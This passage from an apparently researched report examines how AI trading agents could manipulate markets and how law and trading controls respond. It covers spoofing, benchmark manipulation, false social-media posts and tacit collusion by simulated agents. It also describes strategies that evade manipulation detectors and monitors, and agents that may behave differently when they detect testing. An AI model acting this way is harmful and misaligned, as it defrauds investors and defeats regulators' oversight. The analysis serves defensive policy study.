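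### Unanswered questions for the regulator

Eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee responded quickly to Robinhood's launch, writing on 23 June to Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They accepted that agents might help investors make faster and better-informed decisions, but raised concerns about investor protection and market integrity (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

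The signatories asked what oversight and guidance existed, and whether the SEC had evaluated the risks. They also asked about the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves, according to *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), from Rep. Bill Foster's office. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), adds that they asked whether existing securities laws were sufficient or Congress needed to act.

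The letter contained 13 questions, with answers requested by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August, and notes that the SEC had discussed agentic finance more generally without addressing these questions. This check by one blogger does not rule out a private reply or a later one.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, had already listed AI agents as a new risk area in its 2026 report. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA warned that poorly tuned reward functions could lead agents to make decisions that hurt investors or markets. The benchmark experiment is an example, because the manipulator's reward included its gain on the contract. FINRA recommends that brokers track what agents do and decide where people need to supervise them.

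### Why a lack of known cases proves little

A learning agent that manipulated a live market without anyone designing it to would be stronger evidence than any simulation, but none of the live episodes described earlier is such a case. A person planned the Mango Markets scheme, and nobody has shown that the false tweet of 2013 or the false headline of 2025 was an attempt to profit. A case could still occur and remain unknown, because somebody would have to detect the manipulation, trace it to a program and establish that no person had asked for it.

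Even a retail agent's conduct would be difficult to trace. Robinhood can tell which orders come from agentic accounts, because those accounts are separate. To learn why an outside agent placed an order, an investigator would also need its instructions and reasoning, which the customer or the AI company may hold. A broker may not notice a program that someone builds at home and connects to an ordinary account.

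A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* cases have occurred, that investigators detect each one with probability *d*, and that they correctly attribute a detected case to a learning agent with probability *a*. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of them becomes known is

$$(1 - d\,a)^n$$

With invented probabilities and 20 cases, the results are:

| Chance of detection | Chance of correct attribution | Chance that all 20 cases stay unknown |
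|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 80% | Less than 0.01% |

Somebody might initially think that 20 cases and no cases are equally likely. With the probabilities in the top row, not hearing of any cases should lower their estimate for 20 cases only from 50% to 45%. With those in the bottom row, it should almost rule out 20 cases.

Better records would therefore make a lack of enforcement cases more reassuring. The CNA commentary proposes that AI companies disclose how much their customers use their models for autonomous trading, and that regulators register every autonomous trading system, however small. Either measure would make attribution easier, although investigators would still need an agent's instructions to find out whether its owner had asked it to manipulate the market. The lack of cases may also reflect how recent these agents are, since enforcement commonly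 takes years and Robinhood's customers had been able to connect agents for only about six months when the traders spoke to Risk.net.

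## Who is liable when nobody intended the manipulation

If investigators find that a trading agent was instructed only to make a profit, a manipulation case in the United States could end there. Most American rules against manipulation require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent, and courts do not recognise a program as having a state of mind. European Union rules depend much less on intent, so the same trades could lead to a fine in Paris even if they went unpunished in New York.

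### The American tests

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of trades that creates active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. Without the purpose requirement, this description would also fit an ordinary large purchase.

Section 10(b) of the same Act is broader, prohibiting manipulative or deceptive devices that break the SEC's rules, chiefly Rule 10b-5, which covers false statements and fraudulent schemes. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that private plaintiffs must prove an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and in 1980 it applied a similar requirement to the SEC. Appeals courts have since accepted recklessness in fraud cases, which roughly means ignoring a danger that was known or obvious. Proving recklessness may help less in manipulation cases. In *How Artificial Intelligence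 Will Shape Securities Regulation*, the law professor Gabriel Rauterberg (2025), who also worked on the benchmark experiments and on the law paper by Barr and co-authors, describes the two main requirements in such cases as a manipulative act and scienter (the required state of mind) "construed as intent".

The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and similar contracts, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The trader must have that intent when placing the order, so cancelling after a genuine change of mind is legal. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough. The Act's ban on spoofing does not cover shares, so the SEC has to pursue spoofing in shares under more general rules.

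### How a court found intent in a program

The first criminal case under the spoofing ban concerned Michael Coscia, who traded futures in 2011 with two programs he had commissioned. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) describes one round of copper trades in *USA v. Michael Coscia*. Coscia offered five contracts at a price of 32755, just above the market. His program then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand look strong, and the five contracts sold. To buy them back, it placed a small order at 32750 and offered to sell 184 contracts at slightly higher prices, which made supply look plentiful. It cancelled the large orders as soon as the small one traded.

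The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on five contracts. Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anybody could have traded against them. His lawyers also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The appeals court replied that an honest trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, whereas Coscia never intended his large orders to trade.

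The most direct evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs and testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled a large order once a few milliseconds had passed, part of it had traded, or the small order had traded in full. Coscia had no similar protection to keep his small orders from trading. When regulators asked him why, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

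The trading records supported Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones did. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. A jury convicted him, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and a three-year prison sentence. Ripple notes that no single piece of evidence in such a case has to prove spoofing by itself.

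### Why a learned strategy leaves less evidence

Suppose Byrd's learned spoofer had traded in Coscia's place. The exchange's records might look much the same, but they would be weaker evidence of anyone's state of mind. Coscia's fill rates were evidence of his intent because he had commissioned programs that would produce them. A firm that had trained an agent for profit could truthfully say it had not known what the agent would do with large orders. Nobody would have talked to a programmer about decoys, and the code would contain no cancellation rules. The developers' documents would describe a reward, a list of permitted actions and some training data.

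The agent cannot provide the intent that the spoofing ban requires. A Q-learning agent makes a new choice at every step, so it has no stored plan to cancel an order when it places one, but its estimated value for placing the order reflects what it usually earns afterwards, including by cancelling. An investigator could run the agent thousands of times and count how often it lets such an order trade. If only about 0.08% of these orders traded, that would show that the agent reliably behaves like a spoofer, but the ban applies to a "person" who intends to cancel.

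Intent is easier to prove once somebody at the firm notices the manipulation. If testers reported that an agent made its money by cancelling large orders, and a manager deployed it anyway, their emails could be evidence of intent, as Park's testimony was. This gives firms a reason not to test their agents. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person already suspected the truth. A firm that never tested its agent could therefore be in a better legal position than one that tested it and ignored a warning.

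### The European tests

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by its effects. It covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that are likely to hold a price at an artificial level. It expressly includes orders that an algorithm places and cancels. These provisions do not mention intent. A trader can escape liability by showing both that they had a legitimate reason and that they followed an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has formally recognised.

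The article prohibits spreading false or misleading information if the person "knew, or ought to have known" this, which is close to a negligence test. It also prohibits taking a position in an asset, voicing an opinion about it in the media and then profiting from the opinion's effect on the price, unless the speaker properly discloses the position. This second prohibition can apply even if the opinion is sincere and correct.

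Intent still affects the punishment. A companion directive requires EU countries to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. A regulator might therefore fine a firm for its agent's trades even if a prosecutor could not convict anyone.

In his University of Hamburg doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) nevertheless finds significant gaps in the EU framework. He wants a clearer definition of manipulation and considers the rules on liability and enforcement too fragmented. An effects-based rule can still be uncertain if regulators disagree about what counts as a misleading signal or an artificial price.

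### Applying the tests to three agents

The table assumes that each agent traded in a market the rule covers and that nobody at its firm intended the result:

| Rule | State of mind required | Benchmark trader | Posting trader | Silent colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | No | No | No |
| US section 10(b) | Intent, or recklessness in many fraud cases | Unlikely | Possibly | No |
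| US spoofing ban | Intent to cancel | No | No | No |
| EU misleading signals or artificial prices | None stated | Probably | Possibly | Unlikely |
| EU false information | Knew or ought to have known | No | Probably | No |
| EU undisclosed position | None stated | No | Possibly | No |

The benchmark trader bought at a loss to raise the value of its contract. The spoofing ban does not apply, because the scheme worked only if its orders were filled. Section 9(a)(2) would be awkward to apply even to a human who did this on purpose, because the benchmark rises whether or not the purchases induce anyone else to buy.

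Rauterberg thinks a person who deliberately traded this way would plausibly have committed manipulation. *Mulheren* shows that even this is uncertain. The appeals court had misgivings about the government's theory that buying shares solely to raise their price was illegal under Rule 10b-5. It assumed the theory was right but still overturned the conviction because the evidence of Mulheren's purpose was too weak. If intent is this hard to prove against a human trader, it will be harder to prove against a firm whose agent found the strategy itself.

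EU regulators would have a simpler case. They could argue that the purchases held the price at an artificial level, and Article 12 separately prohibits behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. The firm's contracts would help show that it had no legitimate reason to overpay.

The posting trader is more exposed to liability in both the US and the EU. One of its posts described a sale of 10,000 shares that had never happened, and Rule 10b-5 covers false statements of important facts. The SEC would still have to show that somebody at the firm knew about the false posts or recklessly ignored the danger. Recklessness seems provable, because language models are widely known to invent facts and the firm would have let one publish about two posts a minute without checking them. For the same reason, an EU regulator could argue that the firm ought to have known about the false posts.

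The rule on undisclosed positions would apply even if every post were true. But a regulator would have to show that the agent took a position before posting and then profited from the posts' effect on the price. Byrd's published results do not show this. The firm could avoid the rule by disclosing the agent's position with each post, but that would be difficult because the agent could reverse its position every 30 seconds and the notice might be out of date before anybody read it.

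Liability is hardest to establish for the silent colluders. They published nothing false, cancelled no orders and bought less than competing traders would have. Antitrust law does not help, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement and its EU counterpart requires at least a concerted practice. Rivals that merely adapt to each other's behaviour generally break neither rule. The planning agents that drove up a price and then sold to trend followers are easier to accuse, since an EU regulator could call the inflated price artificial.

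### Whether existing law is enough

Some of these results may look worse than they are, because a person or firm always puts the agent into the market. This view starts from the principle, stated in Hal Ashton's *What criminal and civil law tell us about safe RL* (2021), that algorithms are subject to the same laws as any other participant on an exchange. Somebody at the firm chose the agent's reward, allowed it to cancel orders and gave it money to trade with, and the firm keeps the profit.

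The best version of the argument also includes the point that regulators do not always have to prove intent. The Supreme Court's 1980 decision allowed the SEC to rely on negligence under parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities. The SEC could use those parts against a firm whose agent sold shares after posting false claims about them. Brokers and trading firms also have duties to supervise their systems, and a firm that keeps running an agent after a warning can no longer claim ignorance. On this view, a new law written for AI would add little and might soon be out of date.

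The main objection is that finding a defendant does not establish an offence. American law normally makes a firm responsible for what its employees do at work, so an employee's intent can count as the firm's. If only the agent devised the scheme, there may be no employee whose intent could count. Section 17(a) does not solve this problem for the benchmark trader, because the trader made no false statements and mostly harmed people who never traded with it.

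The securities lawyer Joseph Hall developed this objection in a series of articles in 2026. According to *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), a set of summaries from his firm, Davis Polk, Hall writes that manipulation doctrine is "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market" and argues that liability, disclosure and enforcement all depend on connecting conduct to people and judging their intent and control. An agent that plans and acts for long periods without human direction makes it harder to say who decided what.

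Hall wants Congress to act promptly, in contrast to the "trial-and-error enforcement approach" (quoted by Davis Polk) that the United States took with cryptocurrency. His concern is reasonable, because years of individual cases can leave honest firms unsure of the rules. But cases also reveal facts that a legislature needs. If Congress acted now, it would have to decide what a careful firm should do before anybody has documented how a learning agent manipulated a live market. Rauterberg calls the problem "serious and imminent", but his evidence comes from simulations.

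In September, Hall (2026) wrote that his summer articles had treated two situations as hypothetical. In one, a system develops a manipulative strategy that no human designed. In the other, systems coordinate without any agreement among the firms that deployed them. Better proof of what each firm intended would only show that nobody had agreed to anything, so dealing with such coordination would require changing the definition of manipulation or collusion.

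### Liability for careless deployment

One reform would keep the existing prohibitions but punish firms for deploying an agent recklessly or negligently. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill of this kind, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, in December 2023. Rauterberg says his team's research partly inspired it. The bill would have removed the scienter requirement for anyone who deployed an AI system that broke the securities laws, unless that person "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. Rauterberg concludes that this would in effect have replaced scienter with a negligence standard. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025.

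The attraction of a negligence rule is that it concerns choices people actually made. A court would not have to decide what an agent intended, only whether its owner took sensible precautions. Lawyers sometimes express the idea as a comparison of costs. Skipping a precaution is careless if

$$B < (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the harm if the agent manipulates the market, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of that harm without and with the precaution. If a test costs $200,000 a year and cuts the chance of a $5 million harm from 10% to 2%, it reduces the expected harm by $400,000. That is more than the test costs, so it would be careless not to run it.

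A negligence rule would also give firms less reason to avoid testing their agents, because failing to test could itself be the violation. A recklessness rule would do less to encourage testing. It requires a danger that was known or obvious, so a firm could argue that a few simulations did not make the danger obvious for its own agent. That argument gets weaker as more experiments appear.

Negligence is hard to apply because nobody knows the probabilities in the formula and there is no settled standard of care. A firm could show a court that its agent scored close to zero on a spoofing detector, but Byrd's penalised agents also scored close to zero, and traders who relied on the order book still lost heavily. If a court accepted the score as a reasonable step, the firm would be protected even when its agent harmed the market. If courts demanded much more, firms could not know in advance whether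 they had done enough.

### Strict liability for the firm

Under strict liability, a firm would pay for its agent's manipulation however careful it had been, so victims could recover their losses and a regulator would not have to assess the firm's tests. The firm would also have a reason to limit how much the agent trades. A negligence rule is less likely to limit trading, because a firm that has passed the required tests can trade as much as it likes.

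The benchmark scheme in the earlier example gained $500 on contracts and made $200 overall. If regulators always caught the scheme and the firm had to pay $500 each time, it would lose $300. If they caught it one time in ten, the expected payment would be only $50, and the scheme would still earn $150 on average. At that detection rate, the payment would have to reach $2,000 to remove the profit. That is well beyond compensation, and a careful firm may think it unfair to pay so much for conduct it could not have foreseen.

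Strict liability would still require a regulator to define what the firm is liable for. It works for a chemical spill because people can identify a spill without knowing what the factory's owner intended. Under section 9(a)(2), however, purpose separates manipulation from other trades that move a price. If a reform removed the purpose requirement without replacing it, any large purchase by an AI agent could become a violation. The FAIRR Act's defence of reasonable steps would have reduced this problem but would not have defined the violation.

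A liability rule could also punish the wrong firm. Azzutti distinguishes between cases in which AI is the victim, has ordinary unintended effects, is consciously misused by people, or manipulates autonomously. An agent that buys heavily because of somebody else's false headline may distort the price as much as a manipulator would. A strict rule would need an exception for such an agent, or it might penalise an owner who had already lost money to the scheme.

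### Judging trades by their effects

A test based on effects would supply the missing definition. Azzutti proposes a "harm-centric" definition of market manipulation, and Rauterberg favours rules that are "more agnostic to participants' intent" and directly promote market quality. Such rules could treat people and programs the same way, and a firm would gain nothing by keeping its developers ignorant of what an agent had learned.

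Regulators could use a test that does not require proof of intent. It adapts the idea from Fox and colleagues that trading is manipulative if its expected profit comes solely from the trader's own effect on the price. An investigator would estimate what the agent would have earned without that effect. In the benchmark example, the agent would have lost $300, so its whole profit came from moving the benchmark. A trader that paid the same $20.30 per unit because it correctly expected the price to reach $21 would have made $700 on 1,000 units even without its own effect on the price.

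The main objection is that honest trades can fail it. Suppose a fund has the same contracts on 10,000 units and needs to buy 1,000 units that afternoon to invest its clients' deposits. Its purchases raise the benchmark by the same 5 cents and earn the same $500 on the contracts. A rule based only on effects would treat the fund as a manipulator, and funds might respond by trading less when benchmarks are being set. The estimate also depends on a model of how other traders would have behaved, which experts for the firm and the regulator could dispute for years.

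Article 12 deals with such cases partly by allowing for legitimate reasons, which again raises the question of whose reasons count. The fund could point to an instruction, given before the trade, to buy 1,000 units. A firm that let its agent choose how much to buy and when could point only to the agent's reward. An effects test with this defence would therefore favour agents with narrow tasks, which are also easier to oversee.

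An effects test is less useful against silent collusion. Dou and colleagues measured harm, including less informative prices, but the traders caused it by placing smaller orders. To prohibit that, a regulator would have to say how much each trader should have bought. Few people would accept a duty to trade more aggressively, especially since a firm might place the same orders out of caution, without considering its rivals.

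### Duties on model developers

The remaining proposals would place duties on companies that supply the agent or the model inside it. The case for these duties is strongest when private investors deploy the agent. A customer who connects a chatbot to a brokerage account cannot examine how the model was trained, but the developer can test the model once for all its customers. The developer may also be the only company able to change the model if many customers' agents behave badly in the same way.

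Azzutti recommends requirements that cover an AI system's entire life, from design to use, and become stricter as the risk increases. He takes this approach from the EU's AI Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading. He acknowledges that his approach departs from technology neutrality, the usual principle that financial rules apply equally whatever tools a firm uses. A drawback is that a firm could avoid the stricter rules by arguing that its program was ordinary software.

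The main objection to placing duties on developers is that they often cannot see what makes an action manipulative. In Byrd's experiment, Meta's language model wrote the posts without information about the shares that another program held. Meta lets people download that model and run it on their own computers, where the company cannot monitor it. Making the developer liable for the trades could also weaken the incentive to prevent manipulation for the firm that set the reward and kept the profit.

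A company that supplies more than the model may already have a broker's duties. LexBlog notes that the legal definition of a broker is broad, and that nobody has settled how it applies to firms that license or enable autonomous trading systems for private investors. The question is hardest when a company also creates the route by which the software sends orders to the market. If regulators treated such a company as a broker, it would have to supervise those orders.

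A narrower duty would require developers to keep old versions of their models so that investigators can replay disputed decisions. When a model runs on the developer's computers, neither the customer nor the broker can preserve this evidence. The duty would not make the developer responsible for a customer's trades.

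## What trading controls catch and what they miss

Liability rules apply after manipulation has caused harm. Other rules require firms to check orders before they reach the market, monitor their programs during trading, and keep records. These controls are good at stopping a program that malfunctions, but much weaker against an agent that does what its training rewarded.

### The rules in force

The main US rule is the SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker's systems must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, or that appear to repeat earlier orders by mistake. Surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately, and the chief executive must certify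 every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule also requires brokers to block orders that would break regulations, but only those they can apply before the order goes in, such as a ban on trading a particular share. This requirement does not cover spoofing, because the evidence that an order is spoofing comes only from what the trader does next.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before using a program, a firm must test it away from the live market and make sure it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also set limits in advance on the program's orders and positions. It must review its systems every year, and the review must include a stress test with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months.

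During trading, the firm's systems must enforce limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. If a strategy runs more than a preset number of times, the system must switch it off until an employee turns it back on. The trader in charge and independent risk staff must monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds. The firm also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange. A surveillance system searches orders and trades for signs of manipulation, normally producing alerts by the start of the next trading day. High-frequency firms must keep detailed order records for five years.

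Recent guidance on AI, such as FINRA's advice to track agents, is more general. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, in areas such as testing and incident management. A private individual who runs an agent through an ordinary brokerage account generally has none of the EU firm's duties, although the broker still checks the orders.

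### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American market maker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived with this setting, that server kept sending orders to the market because the old function no longer registered when a customer's order was complete.

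While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left it with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers faulty too. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

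Several of the controls above would have limited the damage. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. A kill switch would have saved about $10 million, on average, for each minute it cut from the episode. The Market Access Rule was already in force, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

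Knight's program was easy to recognise as faulty once somebody looked, because it traded far too much and lost money. A manipulative agent may trade moderate amounts at a profit, so that its orders stay within the limits and its owner has no financial reason to stop it.

### The posting trader under the same controls

Byrd's posting trader illustrates the problem. The table assumes that a firm ran it in a live market under both sets of rules:

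| Control | What the agent does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits | Orders at most 2,000 shares of a heavily traded company | Passes |
| Credit and position limits | Holds at most 1,000 shares, or is short at most 1,000 | Passes |
| Message limit | Acts about twice a minute | Passes |
| Limit on repeated executions | Acts about 120 times an hour | May pause until an employee restarts it |
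| Real-time monitoring | Barely moves the price | No alert |
| Surveillance for manipulation | Profits from orders that trade, so has no need to spoof | Probably no alert |
| Kill switch | Gives nobody a reason to use it | Stays off |
| Order records | Leaves a full list of orders | Complete, but without the posts |

Even if somebody used the kill switch, it would cancel the agent's orders and leave its posts online.

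Testing before release might not help either. If the firm replayed recorded prices, nobody in the test would read the posts, so the posts would appear to have no effect. If the test included a reader like Byrd's, the agent would make a larger profit, which its developers might welcome as a sign of success.

Some surveillance systems compare trades with later news to find insider trading. They could also compare trades with the firm's own posts, but only if someone entered those posts as news. American brokers must keep their business communications, so a broker's posts might be on file in a separate system. Any pattern linking posts to positions would still be visible only if the two records were combined.

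### Checking orders singly and together

Existing controls are more likely to work against manipulation that uses only orders. In TradeGauntlet, a simulated order book, Nandi and colleagues measured what these controls detect and prevent, and what they cost an honest trader. A gate can reject an order before it reaches the market, while a detector searches the record afterwards.

To measure prevention, the researchers run a strategy twice on the same sequence of random market events. Other traders' quotes react to the order book in the first run and ignore it in the second. The difference in the trader's final wealth *V* is its gain from those reactions:

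$$D = V_{reacting} - V_{ignoring}$$

If a strategy makes 12 in the first run and 5 in the second, 7 of its profit came from moving the price. This comparison is close to the effects test that an investigator could apply after a suspicious trade, but a firm can run it before an agent starts trading. A positive *D* does not prove manipulation, since an agent can also profit from the way others react to an honest order.

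The simpler gate checks each order separately, so it can reject an order for 60 units but accept six orders for 10 units each, which add the same amount to the book. In 40 runs, a script that split its orders this way made an average profit of about 22 units, both with this gate and with no gate. When the researchers added a cap on the agent's total orders on each side of the book, the script lost an average of about 26 units.

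The cap also shows why a lack of alerts can be misleading. The detector for combined orders issues an alert when they reach three times the quantity normally available at the best price, but the cap stops them at twice that quantity, so the detector can never issue one. Similarly, a gate that blocked trades between an agent's own orders reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's accidental self-trading to zero without changing the model.

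Nandi and colleagues then used a search program to vary the size, timing and placement of orders, looking for strategies that gained from moving the price without setting off the fixed detection rules. In a market that reacted strongly to the order book, the program kept about 81% of the script's gain and raised no alerts in 100 test runs.

A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 test sessions that used strategies the search had found. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker. At these rates, if large market makers traded in 1,000 sessions and 10 were manipulative, the detector would flag those 10 and about 149 honest ones, so only about one alert in 16 would be correct. Like Byrd's detector, it was tested on the same kind of strategy it had been trained on, so it might miss other kinds.

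Gates can limit a strategy without recognising it, but they reduced the gain rather than eliminating it. In a comparison of the best strategies the searches found, a cap at twice the normal quantity reduced the gain by 37% to 44%, and a cap at the normal quantity reduced it by 59% to 67%. The gates also reduced completed two-sided trading by about 15% when Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as an honest market maker. Only 9 of its 89 rejected orders exceeded the total cap, while 63 broke a separate limit on how many prices it could quote. A firm might therefore be able to keep the cap with little loss of honest trading if it relaxed the limit on prices.

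These results depend on how prices react to the order book, which Nandi and colleagues partly assumed and partly estimated from one day of trading in five stocks in 2012. When they ran a test in ABIDES, the simulator from Byrd's spoofing experiment, displayed orders moved the price, but making them six times as large had almost no additional effect after one second. Large misleading orders may therefore earn less than TradeGauntlet suggests.

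Alerts were also harder to avoid with real price movements. Without a gate, strategies that had raised no alerts in the calm simulated market raised them in 16 to 23 of 30 real trading periods. A new search for strategies reduced this to three or four periods, but in one setting avoiding the alerts eliminated about 70% of the gain.

### Agents that profit from stress

Limits on one account may also miss an agent that does harm only in a crisis. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagines an agent called Flo that makes money by predicting other traders' orders. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and so amplify any shock. Its trading on normal days might give no sign of this.

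Some investment products already create such opportunities. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent falls in South Korean shares as evidence that leveraged exchange-traded funds can amplify a decline. Suppose a fund promises twice an index's daily return. It has $100 million from investors and borrows another $100 million to hold $200 million of shares. If the index falls 10%, the shares are worth $180 million and the investors' part is $80 million. To keep its promise for the next day, the fund must sell $20 million of shares, reducing its holding to $160 million. Each further percentage point of decline adds $2 million to those sales. An agent that had already sold short could push the price down before the fund sold, then buy from it.

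In April 2025 the committee warned in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. No known case lay behind the warning. Hall had also stressed that he was describing possible future agents. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The closest experimental evidence still comes from the simulated planning agents that inflated a bubble and sold to trend followers.

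In his 2024 speech, Hall called for tight limits on risk and losses, a kill switch, and training on the regulators' rulebook. He also wanted firms to test agents alongside other agents, in stress scenarios designed to expose hidden behaviour. Testing would have to continue after release, because new training can erase what an agent learned earlier. It would also need to show whether the agent follows the rules or merely avoids getting caught, which is difficult to tell from low detector scores like those of Byrd's penalised agents.

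The Bank is also studying whether agents might all sell at once. After Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, Breeden rejected the criticism in an April 2026 letter and described planned tests of herding, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. In June, she said the Bank was running experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Business Quarter describes one collaboration with the BIS, Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

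The committee's November 2026 assessment covered both single agents and groups. The Bank of England noted that recent incidents had shown a growing risk that agents would act against the aims of their developers and users. It called for robust access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing. According to Business Quarter, the committee also warned that many agents together could amplify volatility even if each one worked as intended. It considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the financial firms that completed the full survey used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover every kind of task, so they do not measure how many firms use agents to trade.

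### When a halt makes things worse

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly covered the idea under the headline *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden raised it as a question for the simulations to explore and did not announce a plan.

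A short trading halt could help when a false report sets off selling. In 2013, a pause of a few minutes would have given the Associated Press time to deny the tweet about the White House before more trading programs sold.

The main objection is that a halt can remove the buyers a falling market needs. In the small order book at the start of this reference, buyers want 400 shares at $100.00 and 500 at $99.98. Suppose market-making agents placed both orders and the next buyer is an investor offering $99.50. A seller of 500 shares would receive $49,998. If kill switches first cancel the agents' orders, the seller would receive only $49,750. That trade, 50 cents below the earlier best bid, may set off other firms' alarms and remove more buyers.

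A market-wide halt prevents such trades while it lasts, but traders who expect one have a reason to sell before it begins. The halt also stops people who need cash from selling. If an agent like Flo profits from thin markets, it could earn more by triggering its competitors' kill switches.

Heavy rules can reduce liquidity on ordinary days too, as the 15% fall in Claude Sonnet's two-sided trading suggests. This could partly defeat their purpose, since Gu and colleagues found that spoofing is more profitable in less liquid markets. A better first response to a suspect agent than a full stop would be to block it from opening new positions while letting it reduce existing ones under supervision. A full stop makes more sense for a runaway program like Knight's.

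Another proposal is to segment markets and keep part of the market for people as a fallback. Brunnermeier (2026) recommends this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, arguing that outsiders cannot verify an AI agent's objectives because the agent's way of representing the world may not translate into human concepts. People could then keep trading if the agents had to stop, but each market would have fewer buyers and sellers. The human market might also have little capacity to take over if hardly anyone used it on normal days.

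### Oversight in four layers

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan and colleagues argue that occasional reviews are too slow for agents that keep changing, and propose continuous oversight in four layers. A module beside each model would check its inputs and outputs, and could slow or isolate the model within milliseconds. It would record every intervention in a log that nobody can alter. The firm would combine reports from these modules with information such as its position limits. Regulators would run their own programs on anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would check the whole system.

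The firm's layer could catch the trader that also posts if its data included both posts and positions. The regulator's layer could find agents from several firms acting together, which no firm can detect alone. But anonymised totals might hide the connection between one agent's posts and its trades, so the regulator would need a way to request the original records.

Kurshan and colleagues say their case study on spoofing shows how the layers would isolate harmful behaviour in real time. It describes how Byrd's detector and a similar one could fit into the framework, but does not test the four layers together. The design also lets regulators send compulsory updates to firms' controls. This would speed up the response to a new form of manipulation, but a faulty update could stop many firms' agents at once. Kurshan and colleagues propose varied and independent modules to reduce this kind of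 risk, though these would make the system more complicated.

### What further requirements would add

Five more specific requirements would fill some of the gaps. The table compares what they could reveal or prevent:

| Requirement | Benchmark trader | Spoofer | Posting trader | Silent colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests against traders who react | Only if the test includes its contracts | Yes | Only if the test includes readers | Only if the test includes rivals |
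| Separate permission to publish | No | No | Yes | No |
| Joined records | Yes, if they include contracts | Partly | Yes, with enough data | Unlikely |
| Labels for agent orders | Help to trace it | Help to trace it | Help to trace it | Help to trace them |
| Simulations of many agents | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

Testing an agent against traders who react to it would reveal the most before release. TradeGauntlet's paired runs are a good model, and the cost should be manageable for firms that already train agents in simulators. But the benchmark trader could pass a test that only switched other traders' reactions on and off, because its own trades raised the average price. The firm would also have to run the agent with and without its contracts. Even then, a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, because the simulated traders may be unrealistic and a language model may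 behave differently if it detects the simulation.

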